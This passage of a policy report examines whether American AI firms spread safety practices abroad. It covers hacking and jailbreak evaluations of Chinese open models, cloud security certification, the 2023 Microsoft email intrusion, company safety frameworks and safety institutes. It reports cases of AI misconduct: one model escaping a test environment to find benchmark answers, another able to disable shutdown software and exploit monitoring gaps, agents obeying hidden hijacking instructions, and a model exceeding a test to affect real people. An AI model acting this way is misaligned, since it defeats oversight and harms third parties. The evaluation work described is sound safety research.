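The case for helping defenders is reasonable, but the comparison with closed models leaves out other safeguards. A company that hosts a closed model can watch for attacks and ban the attacker. A somewhat weaker open model may be more dangerous than a closed one because Moonshot cannot see what people do with it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has warned that the growing hacking capabilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

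Moonshot's restraint also has limited effect if its competitors do not follow. DeepSeek reports that its open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so an attacker could download that model instead.

Several things may have led Moonshot to act. A week earlier, China had proposed export controls that would ban technology for generating malware with AI and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. In August, Kimi K3 had drawn criticism after it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. In July, the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. With all these pressures, it is hard to attribute the precaution to either country's market share.

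### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models on September 30, 2025. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 percent. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. On average, agents using R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents using leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

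The gaps are too large to dismiss, even though the US government had a commercial interest in finding them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI tested DeepSeek's models on its own computers rather than through DeepSeek's service, as TechRepublic reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. It did the same in July 2026 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In the safeguard tests, CAISI ran the closed American models with their usual filters but added none to the Chinese ones. The comparison is fair for a company choosing between an American service and a Chinese model it will run without filters. But it does not show how much safety training each developer did, or how well Z.ai protects users of its own service.

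GLM-5.2 did better than might be expected from DeepSeek's earlier results. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the public hijacking attacks worked against it. But when CAISI asked it to develop working attacks on software without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

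The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 that same month, shortly before Moonshot released its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to hack. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. The institutes had switched off those models' system-level safeguards to measure what they could do, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them. A downloaded copy of Kimi K3 comes without such safeguards.

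A Chinese AI-safety group reported similarly mixed results in October 2026. DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The group had no obvious reason to make American products look good, which makes its criticism more convincing.

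Chinese developers might also pick up safety behaviour by training on the answers of American models, a method called distillation. Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. If the accusation is true, the hacking tests suggest that Kimi K3 gained skills from Fable but not its safeguards. A developer that distils a model can keep the useful answers and leave out the refusals, and it cannot copy the monitoring that Anthropic runs on its own computers.

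## Security certificates in cloud computing and AI

A company that rents computers from a cloud provider, or uses a model that an AI developer hosts, has no practical way to inspect the provider's security, but it can ask for a certificate from an outside auditor. American companies dominate the cloud market and hold many of these certificates, so the cloud is a good test of whether a dominant seller takes its safety practices abroad. Several foreign governments wrote their own certification schemes instead of relying only on the assurances that American providers already gave customers at home.

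### How a certificate works

Every scheme lists controls, which are specific measures against security problems. One control might require administrators to log in with both a password and a physical key. Another might require the company to close an employee's accounts the day they leave.

The provider then sets the scope, meaning the products, offices and data centres the auditor will examine. Buyers should read the scope first, because a company can truthfully advertise a certificate that covers its payroll software but not the chatbot a customer wants to buy.

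The auditor looks for evidence that the controls exist and work. To check the rule about departing employees, the auditor might pick 25 people who left last year and compare each person's last day with the day their account closed. If three accounts stayed open for a month, the auditor records a failure. Depending on the scheme, the provider must either fix the problem to get its certificate or let customers read about it in the auditor's report.

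This method is limited because the auditor sees only a sample and spends much of the audit checking records rather than trying to break in. The provider also usually pays the auditor, as with ISO 14001. The results soon go out of date as staff and software change, so auditors typically return every year.

### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and FedRAMP

Business customers in the United States usually ask for a SOC 2 report, an auditor's opinion rather than a certificate, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date, while the more useful Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Providers choose their own controls to meet fairly general criteria, so two companies with clean reports may have quite different security practices. Customers normally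 have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read the report.

ISO/IEC 27001 is more common in Europe and Asia. It grew out of a British standard from the 1990s and is used to certify that an organisation has a system for managing its security risks. The organisation assesses those risks, reviews a list of 93 controls and justifies any it leaves out. Auditors visit every year and repeat the full assessment every three years. The certificate is good evidence that the organisation is managing security, but weaker evidence than a Type 2 report of how well a particular control worked.

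FedRAMP, which the White House budget office set up in 2011, covers cloud services for US federal agencies. It takes its security controls from a catalogue by NIST, the American standards institute, and has traditionally required more than 300 of them for a service of moderate sensitivity. An independent assessor tests the service, but a government official decides whether to authorise it. The provider must then keep sending evidence, such as the results of regular scans for known flaws. FedRAMP exists because the US government, a very large customer, wanted it, and it is the most demanding of the three.

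### Who took certificates abroad

SOC 2 spread from the United States largely through American buyers, in a way that resembles the California effect. A software company in Bangalore, for example, gets a SOC 2 report because customers in Chicago ask for one.

American sellers contributed even less to the spread of ISO/IEC 27001. ISO's survey for 2022 counted 71,549 valid certificates, including about 26,000 in China, 7,000 in Japan and 6,000 in Britain. The United States had only about 2,000, less than 3 percent of the total, although its companies led the world cloud market. By 2024 the total had reached 96,709 certificates covering 179,877 sites, according to Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025).

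Comparisons of these figures between years are unreliable. China did not report to the 2023 survey, which caused a steep fall in the count of ISO's quality certificates, according to Kline's *ISO 9001 Certification Number*. Important certification bodies in other countries also drop in and out of the survey, according to Mesopartner. In addition, a single certificate can cover an American provider's data centres in dozens of countries, while a hundred small Chinese firms need a hundred certificates. The survey therefore understates how many people use certified American services, but it does not support the idea that organisations abroad learned this practice from American sellers.

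Governments had their own requirements. Germany's federal security office published its cloud catalogue, C5, in 2016. C5 audits are much like SOC 2 audits, in that one type checks how controls are designed and the other also tests whether they work over time. German law now requires C5 for many cloud services that handle health data. Japan introduced ISMAP in 2020 as a register of cloud services that its government may buy. Australia's IRAP approves the assessors who check services against the government's security manual, and each agency then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have had services assessed under all three schemes.

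France is the exception, because its SecNumCloud scheme has limited foreign ownership since 2022. An American provider therefore cannot qualify in its own name, however good its security. Google instead licensed its technology to S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls, and S3NS qualified in December 2025.

In each of these countries, the government set the terms as a customer or regulator, and the dominant sellers adapted. Market share probably made adapting easier, because a large provider can spread the cost of an audit over many more customers. Amazon can pay for audits under all of these schemes, while a local company with 200 clients may struggle to pay for an audit under one.

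### One set of controls for many schemes

Although different organizations wrote the schemes, they overlap a great deal. Nearly all cover logins, encryption, backups and the response to an attack. A provider can document each measure once and list the requirements it meets in every scheme, which compliance staff call mapping. For example, requiring administrators to log in with a physical key helps satisfy ISO/IEC 27001's control on secure authentication, SOC 2's criteria on access and several items in NIST's catalogue. The provider can show the same login records to each auditor.

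Suppose a provider wants to meet six schemes with 200 requirements each. If it treated them separately, it would have 1,200 controls to run. If 150 requirements were the same in every scheme, it would need those 150 plus 50 more for each scheme, or 450 in all.

Mapping also tends to make the practice uniform. If Germany required a provider to keep certain records for a year and Japan required six months, the provider could keep them for a year everywhere and satisfy both. Customers in Brazil would then benefit from the German rule even though no Brazilian official had asked for it. This works especially well for a cloud service, because the same engineers and much of the same software run data centres in many countries, which makes the fixed cost of a separate version high.

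Cloud providers can sometimes afford to maintain separate systems with different security controls. Amazon and Microsoft run separate clouds for sensitive American government work, where they can apply stricter controls without offering them to other customers.

The provider's certificate also does not cover the customer's own security practices. A Kenyan bank that moves to a certified American cloud gets the benefit of the provider's guards, locks and backup power on the first day. But if the bank's staff share one password or leave a database open to the internet, the provider's auditor will not notice, because the bank is outside the scope of the audit.

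### Europe's unfinished cloud certificate

The European Union has tried to replace its members' separate cloud certification schemes with a single one. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a draft of the scheme, EUCS, in 2020. National schemes should normally disappear once the EU adopts EUCS, according to Agence Europe's *Adoption of European Cyber Certification Scheme postponed once again*. A provider could then hold one certificate for the whole EU.

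Member states could not agree on whether the certificate should cover who owns the provider. France wanted the highest level to protect data from foreign governments, since American law can force an American company to hand over data it stores in Europe. The company may face such an order even if its data centre passes every technical test. Other countries, including the Netherlands, worried that the French approach would shut out the best providers. In June 2024 officials took the scheme off the agenda of the expert group that was due to approve it. A year later Eurosmart's *European Cybersecurity certification scheme for Cloud Services and compatibility with EU regulations* (2025) still argued for an additional "high+" level.

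On January 20, 2026, the European Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act that would base EU certificates solely on technical criteria, according to Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026). Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026) reports that the final draft of EUCS, the EU's cloud certification scheme, was still pending that February. In its *Cybersecurity package*, the Commission says it expects work on the scheme to resume, while other laws address sovereignty.

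The most important of those laws is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed on June 3, 2026. It would create four assurance levels for cloud services that public bodies buy. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that the proposal was still going through the EU's legislative process in mid-November, and that several organisations, most of them non-European, considered it discriminatory. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026), a report for the think tank Open Future, argues that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help European alternatives grow.

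The European Parliamentary Research Service also notes that American firms dominate almost every major layer of software in Europe. This dominance gave European politicians a reason to write their own rules. If market leaders set the rules, American assurances should have become the norm there easily. So far, the politicians have agreed much more easily on technical controls than on who should own the provider.

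### The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted service for organisations. Microsoft's cloud had SOC 2 reports, ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and FedRAMP authorisation at the time. The most thorough account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and private security experts.

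When someone logs in to such a service, the provider issues a token, a digital pass that lets the person in without entering the password again. The provider signs the token with a secret key, and the email service checks the signature. The hackers had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016, so they could sign their own tokens.

Two further mistakes by Microsoft made the stolen key far more useful to the hackers. First, the key still worked, although Microsoft had intended to retire it in March 2021. The company had replaced such keys by hand until that year, when it stopped after the process led to a large outage. It had no alarm to warn staff about old keys. Second, the key should have opened only consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open the mailboxes of businesses and governments too. Together, these mistakes let the hackers get into essentially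 any Exchange Online account in the world.

The hackers targeted 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its work nine months later, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the signing key.

The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that the government's compliance rules did not consistently require sound handling of keys and tokens, so an auditor could have checked every requirement and still missed the problem.

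Other large American providers did better than Microsoft. Google had automated the replacement of keys where it could and kept a record of many of the tokens it issued, which makes forged tokens easier to spot. Each signature from Amazon's system authorised only one action. Both companies held much the same certificates as Microsoft, so a customer comparing certificates would have seen little difference between the three companies. The certificates shared this weakness with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

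The board wanted to keep certification. It recommended that FedRAMP re-examine old authorisations, call in experts for special reviews when the stakes are high, and require providers to give customers better records of who has opened their data.

### The log that caught the hackers

The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. The department's security team had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that searched for unusual activity in a log recording each time someone opened a message. The rule raised an alert in mid-June 2023. The team could write it only because the department paid for Microsoft's premium licence, which customers needed to see the log.

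Few if any of the other victims had paid for the better logging. The British victims had not, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity in their accounts. The US Commerce Department was in the same position. Microsoft switched on the better logging for the department after the attack, but could not recover records it had never collected.

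Carmakers often varied safety equipment by country, whereas Microsoft varied access to the log by price, so an American department and a British one could both go without it. Microsoft earned money from this because customers paid extra for the log. In the rule for choosing between one version and two, b was positive for some buyers and close to zero for others, and Microsoft sold each group a different version.

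The intrusion made that hard to defend. Practical 365's *Purview Audit Standard Searches Still Malfunctioning* recounts that on July 19, 2023, under pressure from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Microsoft promised "worldwide customers" wider security logs at no additional cost. Microsoft then announced that customers with its standard auditing service would get 30 more kinds of log and have their records kept for 180 days instead of 90. Business customers around the world got the longer storage first, and governments got it soon afterwards.

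The email log took longer, and US federal agencies got it first. Microsoft tested the expanded logs with a group of agencies for six months. CISA announced that in February 2024 Microsoft made them available to every federal agency using its auditing service, regardless of the agency's licence.

Customers outside the US government got the email log on May 20, 2024, when a Microsoft employee posting as arishojaswi (2024) announced in *Increased security visibility through new Standard Logs in Microsoft Purview Audit* that it was available in preview to all worldwide and government customers. CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025) says the rollout ended in June 2024. Microsoft had planned the full release for late June to mid-September in an earlier notice, so some customers may have waited until the autumn. A British ministry or a Brazilian company with a standard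 licence therefore got the log about three months after the last American agencies and nearly a year after the attack.

Some customers also had to configure auditing themselves. Office 365 for IT Pros complained in *Microsoft Finally Delivers Promised Audit Events to Purview Audit Standard Tenants* (2024) that administrators had to run a command for each mailbox on a standard licence, and that Microsoft did not add the new records to mailboxes with customised settings. In January 2025 CISA noted that several cheaper business licences included auditing but did not switch it on by default, although Microsoft planned to change this. Customers on those licences are often small firms, which are the least likely to have someone who knows about the setting.

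The case is similar to ChatGPT's protections for teenagers. An embarrassing failure and pressure from the American government made Microsoft act, and its large share of the office software market then brought the protection to customers in many countries without any foreign government needing to pass a law. But those customers received only a log. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail, and that its size would make this difficult for smaller ones. The State Department's detection rule drew on three years of experience with suspicious access to mailboxes, which Microsoft's rollout could not supply.

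### A certificate for managing AI

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a certifiable standard for managing AI, in December 2023. It applies to organisations that provide or use AI and requires them to set up, maintain and keep improving a system for managing it, according to the OECD (2026). An organisation writes an AI policy, makes named people responsible for it, assesses how its AI systems could harm people and audits its own work. An outside auditor then checks that the management system exists and that staff follow it.

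The standard has controls on testing AI systems and on telling users about incidents, but it sets no score that a model must reach, so the certificate does not mean that a model is safe. The organisation largely decides which tests to run and what result is good enough. An auditor could confirm that a developer followed every step of its testing plan without learning whether the model would help someone build a biological weapon.

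Anthropic obtained the certificate in January 2025. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* also mentions 2025 certifications for IBM's Granite models, the automation company UiPath and Singapore's Changi Airport. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for some of their AI services. An airport that uses AI to manage its terminals and a company that trains some of the world's most capable models can have the same certificate, although the harm they could do is very different. A buyer has to read the certificate's scope to learn what the auditor examined.

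There seems to be no reliable public count of these certificates by country. Global STD's summary of the ISO survey for 2024 does not include the standard. Most of the certified organisations named here are American, but this is weak evidence about who leads, because such a list mainly reflects which companies advertise their certificates in English.

The AI certificate could still spread quickly, whether or not companies test their models any better. Its standard has the same basic structure as ISO/IEC 27001, so a company that already has the security certificate can reuse much of its paperwork and combine the audits. A separate standard for auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in 2025 and should make certificates from different auditors easier to compare.

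There is also no good evidence that ISO/IEC 42001 changes what companies test or disclose. Anthropic's case suggests that the certificate may often record practices a company already has. The company published its first safety framework in September 2023, three months before the standard came out and more than a year before its own certification. A less careful company might change more, since it would have to start assessing risks and keeping records that an outsider will read. To find out, researchers would need to compare how testing and disclosure changed at such companies after certification with how they changed at similar uncertified companies over the same period.

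Until someone does this, a hospital in Nairobi choosing a medical chatbot should treat the certificate as a sign that the supplier is organised. It would learn more about safety by asking the supplier for results from tests conducted in Swahili, and it could make providing them a condition of the contract.

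## AI evaluations and company safety frameworks

An AI developer certified under ISO/IEC 42001 still decides for itself which dangers to test for and what result is good enough. Since 2023, the leading American developers have written these decisions into safety frameworks, which list the risks they test for and what they will do if a model crosses a stated threshold. If market dominance spreads safety practices, foreign developers should be adopting similar frameworks, because American companies make the most capable models and sell them almost everywhere except China.

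### From a risk to a decision

A developer first chooses which risks to test for. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, compared twelve frameworks and found that the most common concerns were that AI could help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks or automate AI research. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation, while the Canadian company Cohere focuses on more everyday harms, such as malware and discrimination.

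The developer then sets a threshold. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared, one threshold was a model's ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Most thresholds are descriptions rather than numbers, so someone at the company has to judge how much help counts as significant.

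Testers can start by giving a model something like a written exam on virology. This is cheap, but a good score does not show that a novice could do anything dangerous with the answers. An uplift trial is more convincing. Researchers give one group of volunteers the model and another only ordinary sources, such as a search engine, and compare how well they do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, found that none of nine leading developers had run such a trial on its current flagship model.

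Testers also have to draw out the model's full abilities. A model that refuses every question about pathogens will fail the virology exam, even if it is capable of passing and someone could later remove its refusals. Testers therefore often use a version without refusals and give it tools. Developers call this elicitation, and seven of the twelve frameworks commit to it.

Some developers bring in outside testers. In June 2026, METR tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its own hardest software tasks (METR 2026). The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, so METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged, partly from extra information Anthropic provided, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. Outside tests can also come too late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that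 its external testing ended only after a period of broad use inside the company.

Finally, the developer publishes the results and acts on them. It may add filters, better protect the model's parameters from theft, or delay the release. Nine of the twelve frameworks describe when the company would stop a release, and eight describe when it would stop development. A company that copied every step except this final step would learn about its model's dangers without reducing them.

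### How frameworks spread

METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. ChatGPT had far more users than Anthropic's Claude, so the market leader followed a small competitor. The companies hire from the same small group of researchers, and several of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Governments were also pushing for such policies, and before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies.

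At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds for severe risks, and the original signatories had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to do so. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 published theirs in the first days of that month, and xAI published a draft. The deadline explains this timing much better than any change in market share.

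METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists which signatories had kept the promise by December 2025. Sorted by home country, with Google DeepMind under its American owner, they were:

| Home country | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 0 |
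| Total | 20 | 12 |

IBM and Samsung did slightly more than the table shows. IBM published a summary of how it governs AI, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

METR looked for nine elements in companies' safety frameworks, including thresholds, regular testing and conditions for stopping. Of the three frameworks from outside the United States, G42's has all nine, that of Naver, a South Korean internet company, has five, and Cohere's has four. Neither Naver nor Cohere set capability thresholds, which specify the test results that would require stronger safeguards. But the American chip company Nvidia did not set any either.

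G42 had a special reason to be thorough. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024, under an agreement in which the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about safe and responsible AI. The investment and the agreement gave Microsoft and the American government influence over G42 that ordinary software sales would not have. This resembles Prakash and Potoski's finding that investors can carry a practice abroad.

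Even the American frameworks are weak by the standards of other industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management. The median score is about 18 percent, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would get 54 percent. According to the study, some commitments are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them.

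Some American states have since written this practice into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did, while stricter bills failed. Leading companies can therefore spread a practice by giving legislators something to copy. But a new framework from an American developer is now weaker evidence of voluntary adoption, because the company may be obeying the law.

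### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, tries twice a year to measure whether companies test well, which a count of frameworks does not show. For its Summer 2026 index, seven outside experts used evidence collected up to June 3, 2026, to grade nine companies in six categories covering 37 indicators.

| Company | Home country | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Answered survey |
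|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C (2.01) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | United States | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D− (0.88) | F | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− (0.87) | F | D− | No |
| xAI | United States | F (0.65) | D− | D | No |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
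| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

The overall grades only partly follow nationality, since xAI scored below two Chinese companies. The reviewers marked it down heavily for Grok's sexualised images, among other things. But every American company scored higher than every foreign one in both risk assessment and safety frameworks. These two categories are the closest to testing against thresholds, so the result suggests that this practice has mostly stayed in the United States, where it began.

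The grades depend mainly on public documents, so a company that tests carefully but keeps the results private can look much like one that does not test. The institute also cannot check whether companies' own accounts are true. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer its survey, which probably lowered their grades, both because the reviewers had less evidence and because answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Failure to answer cannot explain every low grade, since Z.ai did answer and still got an F for risk assessment.

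Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators within a category, and not every reviewer graded every category. Small differences, such as the 0.01-point gap between Z.ai and Alibaba, are therefore not meaningful. The institute's own views also affect what it measures. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could test its models thoroughly and still disagree with that statement. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers share the institute's concern about advanced AI.

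These problems make the middle of the overall ranking doubtful, but they are less serious for who publishes a framework, because anyone can check that. The institute found that all five American companies had one and none of the four foreign companies did. It also noted that the American companies had published fuller versions as American and European legal deadlines approached.

### China without American chatbots

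Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. If safety frameworks spread with products, Chinese developers should have been among the last to take an interest in them.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance, an association with close ties to the Chinese government. The companies promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and be open about what the models can and cannot do. Much of this resembled what Western companies had promised, but the Chinese commitments did not include publishing thresholds for catastrophic risks.

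In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a fuller framework. It has "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give an early warning. The laboratory also tested Chinese and American models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking and deceiving people, and reported that some had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red one. Anthropic had introduced recognisably the same practice less than two years earlier.

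Chinese researchers and officials probably did more to bring the practice to China than any product did. China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the association as a victory for Chinese policy advocates who had long warned about catastrophic risks. The government probably backed them mainly because it wanted to take part in international discussions. Prominent Chinese scientists had also been meeting Western colleagues since 2023, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and had signed joint statements with them about dangers that no country should allow.

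American companies still had some influence on Chinese developers, who read the companies' research, could download Meta's open models, and may have wanted to look as responsible as their best-known competitors. This influence came from being ahead in research, so selling more chatbots in a country like Brazil would not have increased it.

Chinese companies have been slower than the Shanghai laboratory to publish safety frameworks. By June 2026 Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published their own. Z.ai had broken a promise it made in Seoul, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had signed only the looser Chinese commitments. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

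Law seems to matter more to these companies than pledges do. The Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to Chinese regulation, not to leadership by the companies. The previous edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) similarly found that China's binding rules on content labels and incident reporting gave Chinese companies a stronger baseline than Western ones on some indicators.

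### Countries that use American models

France is a useful comparison because its people and companies can buy nearly every American model. Its leading developer, Mistral, signed the Seoul commitments, but two years later it had no safety framework, and it got the lowest score in the index. In risk assessment it did no better than the Chinese companies, whose home market is closed to American chatbots. If market share carried safety practices abroad, we would expect Mistral to have done better than those companies. But Mistral is only one company, and it is much smaller than OpenAI or Google, so its results don't settle the question.

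Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. Its customers can download its models, decide how to use them and add the safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine the models too. This is a reasonable defence of missing filters but a poor one of missing tests. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, so Mistral would need to know beforehand if the model was good at designing pathogens.

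South Korea offers better support for the claim about market leaders, since American models are popular there and Naver published a framework soon after the Seoul summit. But Naver had just signed a public promise at that summit, which the South Korean government co-hosted. Naver also sells its own models as an alternative to American ones, so it is more a competitor of the market leaders than a customer.

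There seems to be no public count of how many model releases from developers outside the United States include dangerous-capability results. The closest substitute is the index's evidence on companies. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all routinely publish capability scores, for example in mathematics and coding, when they launch a model. But as of June 3, 2026, all four had an F for risk assessment. The reviewers found little or nothing of substance to assess, and no company's reporting of dangerous-capability tests earned a passing grade. These grades are for companies rather than individual releases, a few of which may have done better.

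American developers do the same to a lesser degree. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that leading developers consistently report capability benchmarks but leave most safety benchmarks blank, according to *The Perilous State of Frontier AI*. Developers have an incentive to report selectively, because high scores in mathematics attract customers and high scores in planning a biological attack attract regulators.

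Scores on hacking tests can inform safety decisions and also advertise a model, which may be why they have begun to appear in Chinese releases. Moonshot at least used its scores to explain why it had removed hacking material from its training data. But DeepSeek's higher score is an advertisement to security companies looking for a model that finds flaws. It would be part of a safety practice only if DeepSeek had said in advance what score would make it withhold the model.

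Most organisations that use AI do not develop models, so they have even less reason to run these tests. A bank in Nairobi that uses ChatGPT for customer service might check whether it answers questions about loans correctly. It would not test whether the model can help make nerve gas, and it could do little about the result. It relies on OpenAI to run that test. American dominance may therefore reduce the number of foreign organisations that know how to test a model, because fewer of them need to build one. The bank's customers still benefit from OpenAI's tests, provided those tests are good.

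### Weaker promises to pause

The strictest part of the early frameworks was a promise to stop if a model became too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Anthropic did so in version 3.0 of its policy, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026. The company had previously committed to pausing, but now it would consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors were doing.

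Although the new version was partly a retreat, Anthropic also promised to publish a detailed risk report every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances. But *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary posted on the online forum LessWrong, complains that the policy no longer contains any hard commitments, only soft ones and aspirations.

Anthropic was the first company to adopt a safety framework, but OpenAI loosened its framework before Anthropic did. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The companies do not seem to have simply copied Anthropic, either in adopting frameworks or in loosening them.

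Competition is a better explanation. A company that pauses loses customers only if its competitors carry on, so a promise to pause becomes easier to keep as more companies make the same promise and mean it. In Katz and Shapiro's terms, v(y) is large for this practice but close to zero for most testing. Each company that drops its promise also makes the others' promises harder to keep. It took two summits and a deadline to spread the frameworks, but companies retreated from them just by reacting to a few competitors.

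By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The institute notes that all of them set a similar condition, that several companies in both the United States and China stop at the same time under terms each could verify.

It is hard to say whether the retreat has spread abroad, because foreign developers had made few promises they could withdraw. METR found conditions for halting a release in the frameworks of G42 and Naver, but the index did not cover either company, and there is no good public evidence that either has weakened those conditions. All four companies known to have retreated are American or American-owned. One of the institute's reviewers argued that Anthropic's decision had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". This is plausible for companies that have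 yet to write a framework, since the best-known one they could copy is now less demanding.

### National safety institutes

Governments also spread evaluation practices through AI safety institutes. Britain created the first national institute in November 2023, and the United States quickly followed. A year later the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They compare methods and run joint tests, including a multilingual exercise that Singapore led.

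Most of these countries have no developer that competes with OpenAI or Google, so their institutes mainly study models made in other countries. These institutes are the best example of evaluation spreading to countries that buy American AI. The popularity of American models gave these countries a reason to begin testing, much as Huawei's sales led Britain to inspect Huawei's equipment. But governments paid for the work, and officials and scientists spread the methods between institutes. China set up its own counterpart, though it is neither a member of the network nor a market for American chatbots.

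The British institute has tested several American models in depth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as it usually did in such tests, and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published a report on the incident in August 2026 and no longer leaves internet access on by default.

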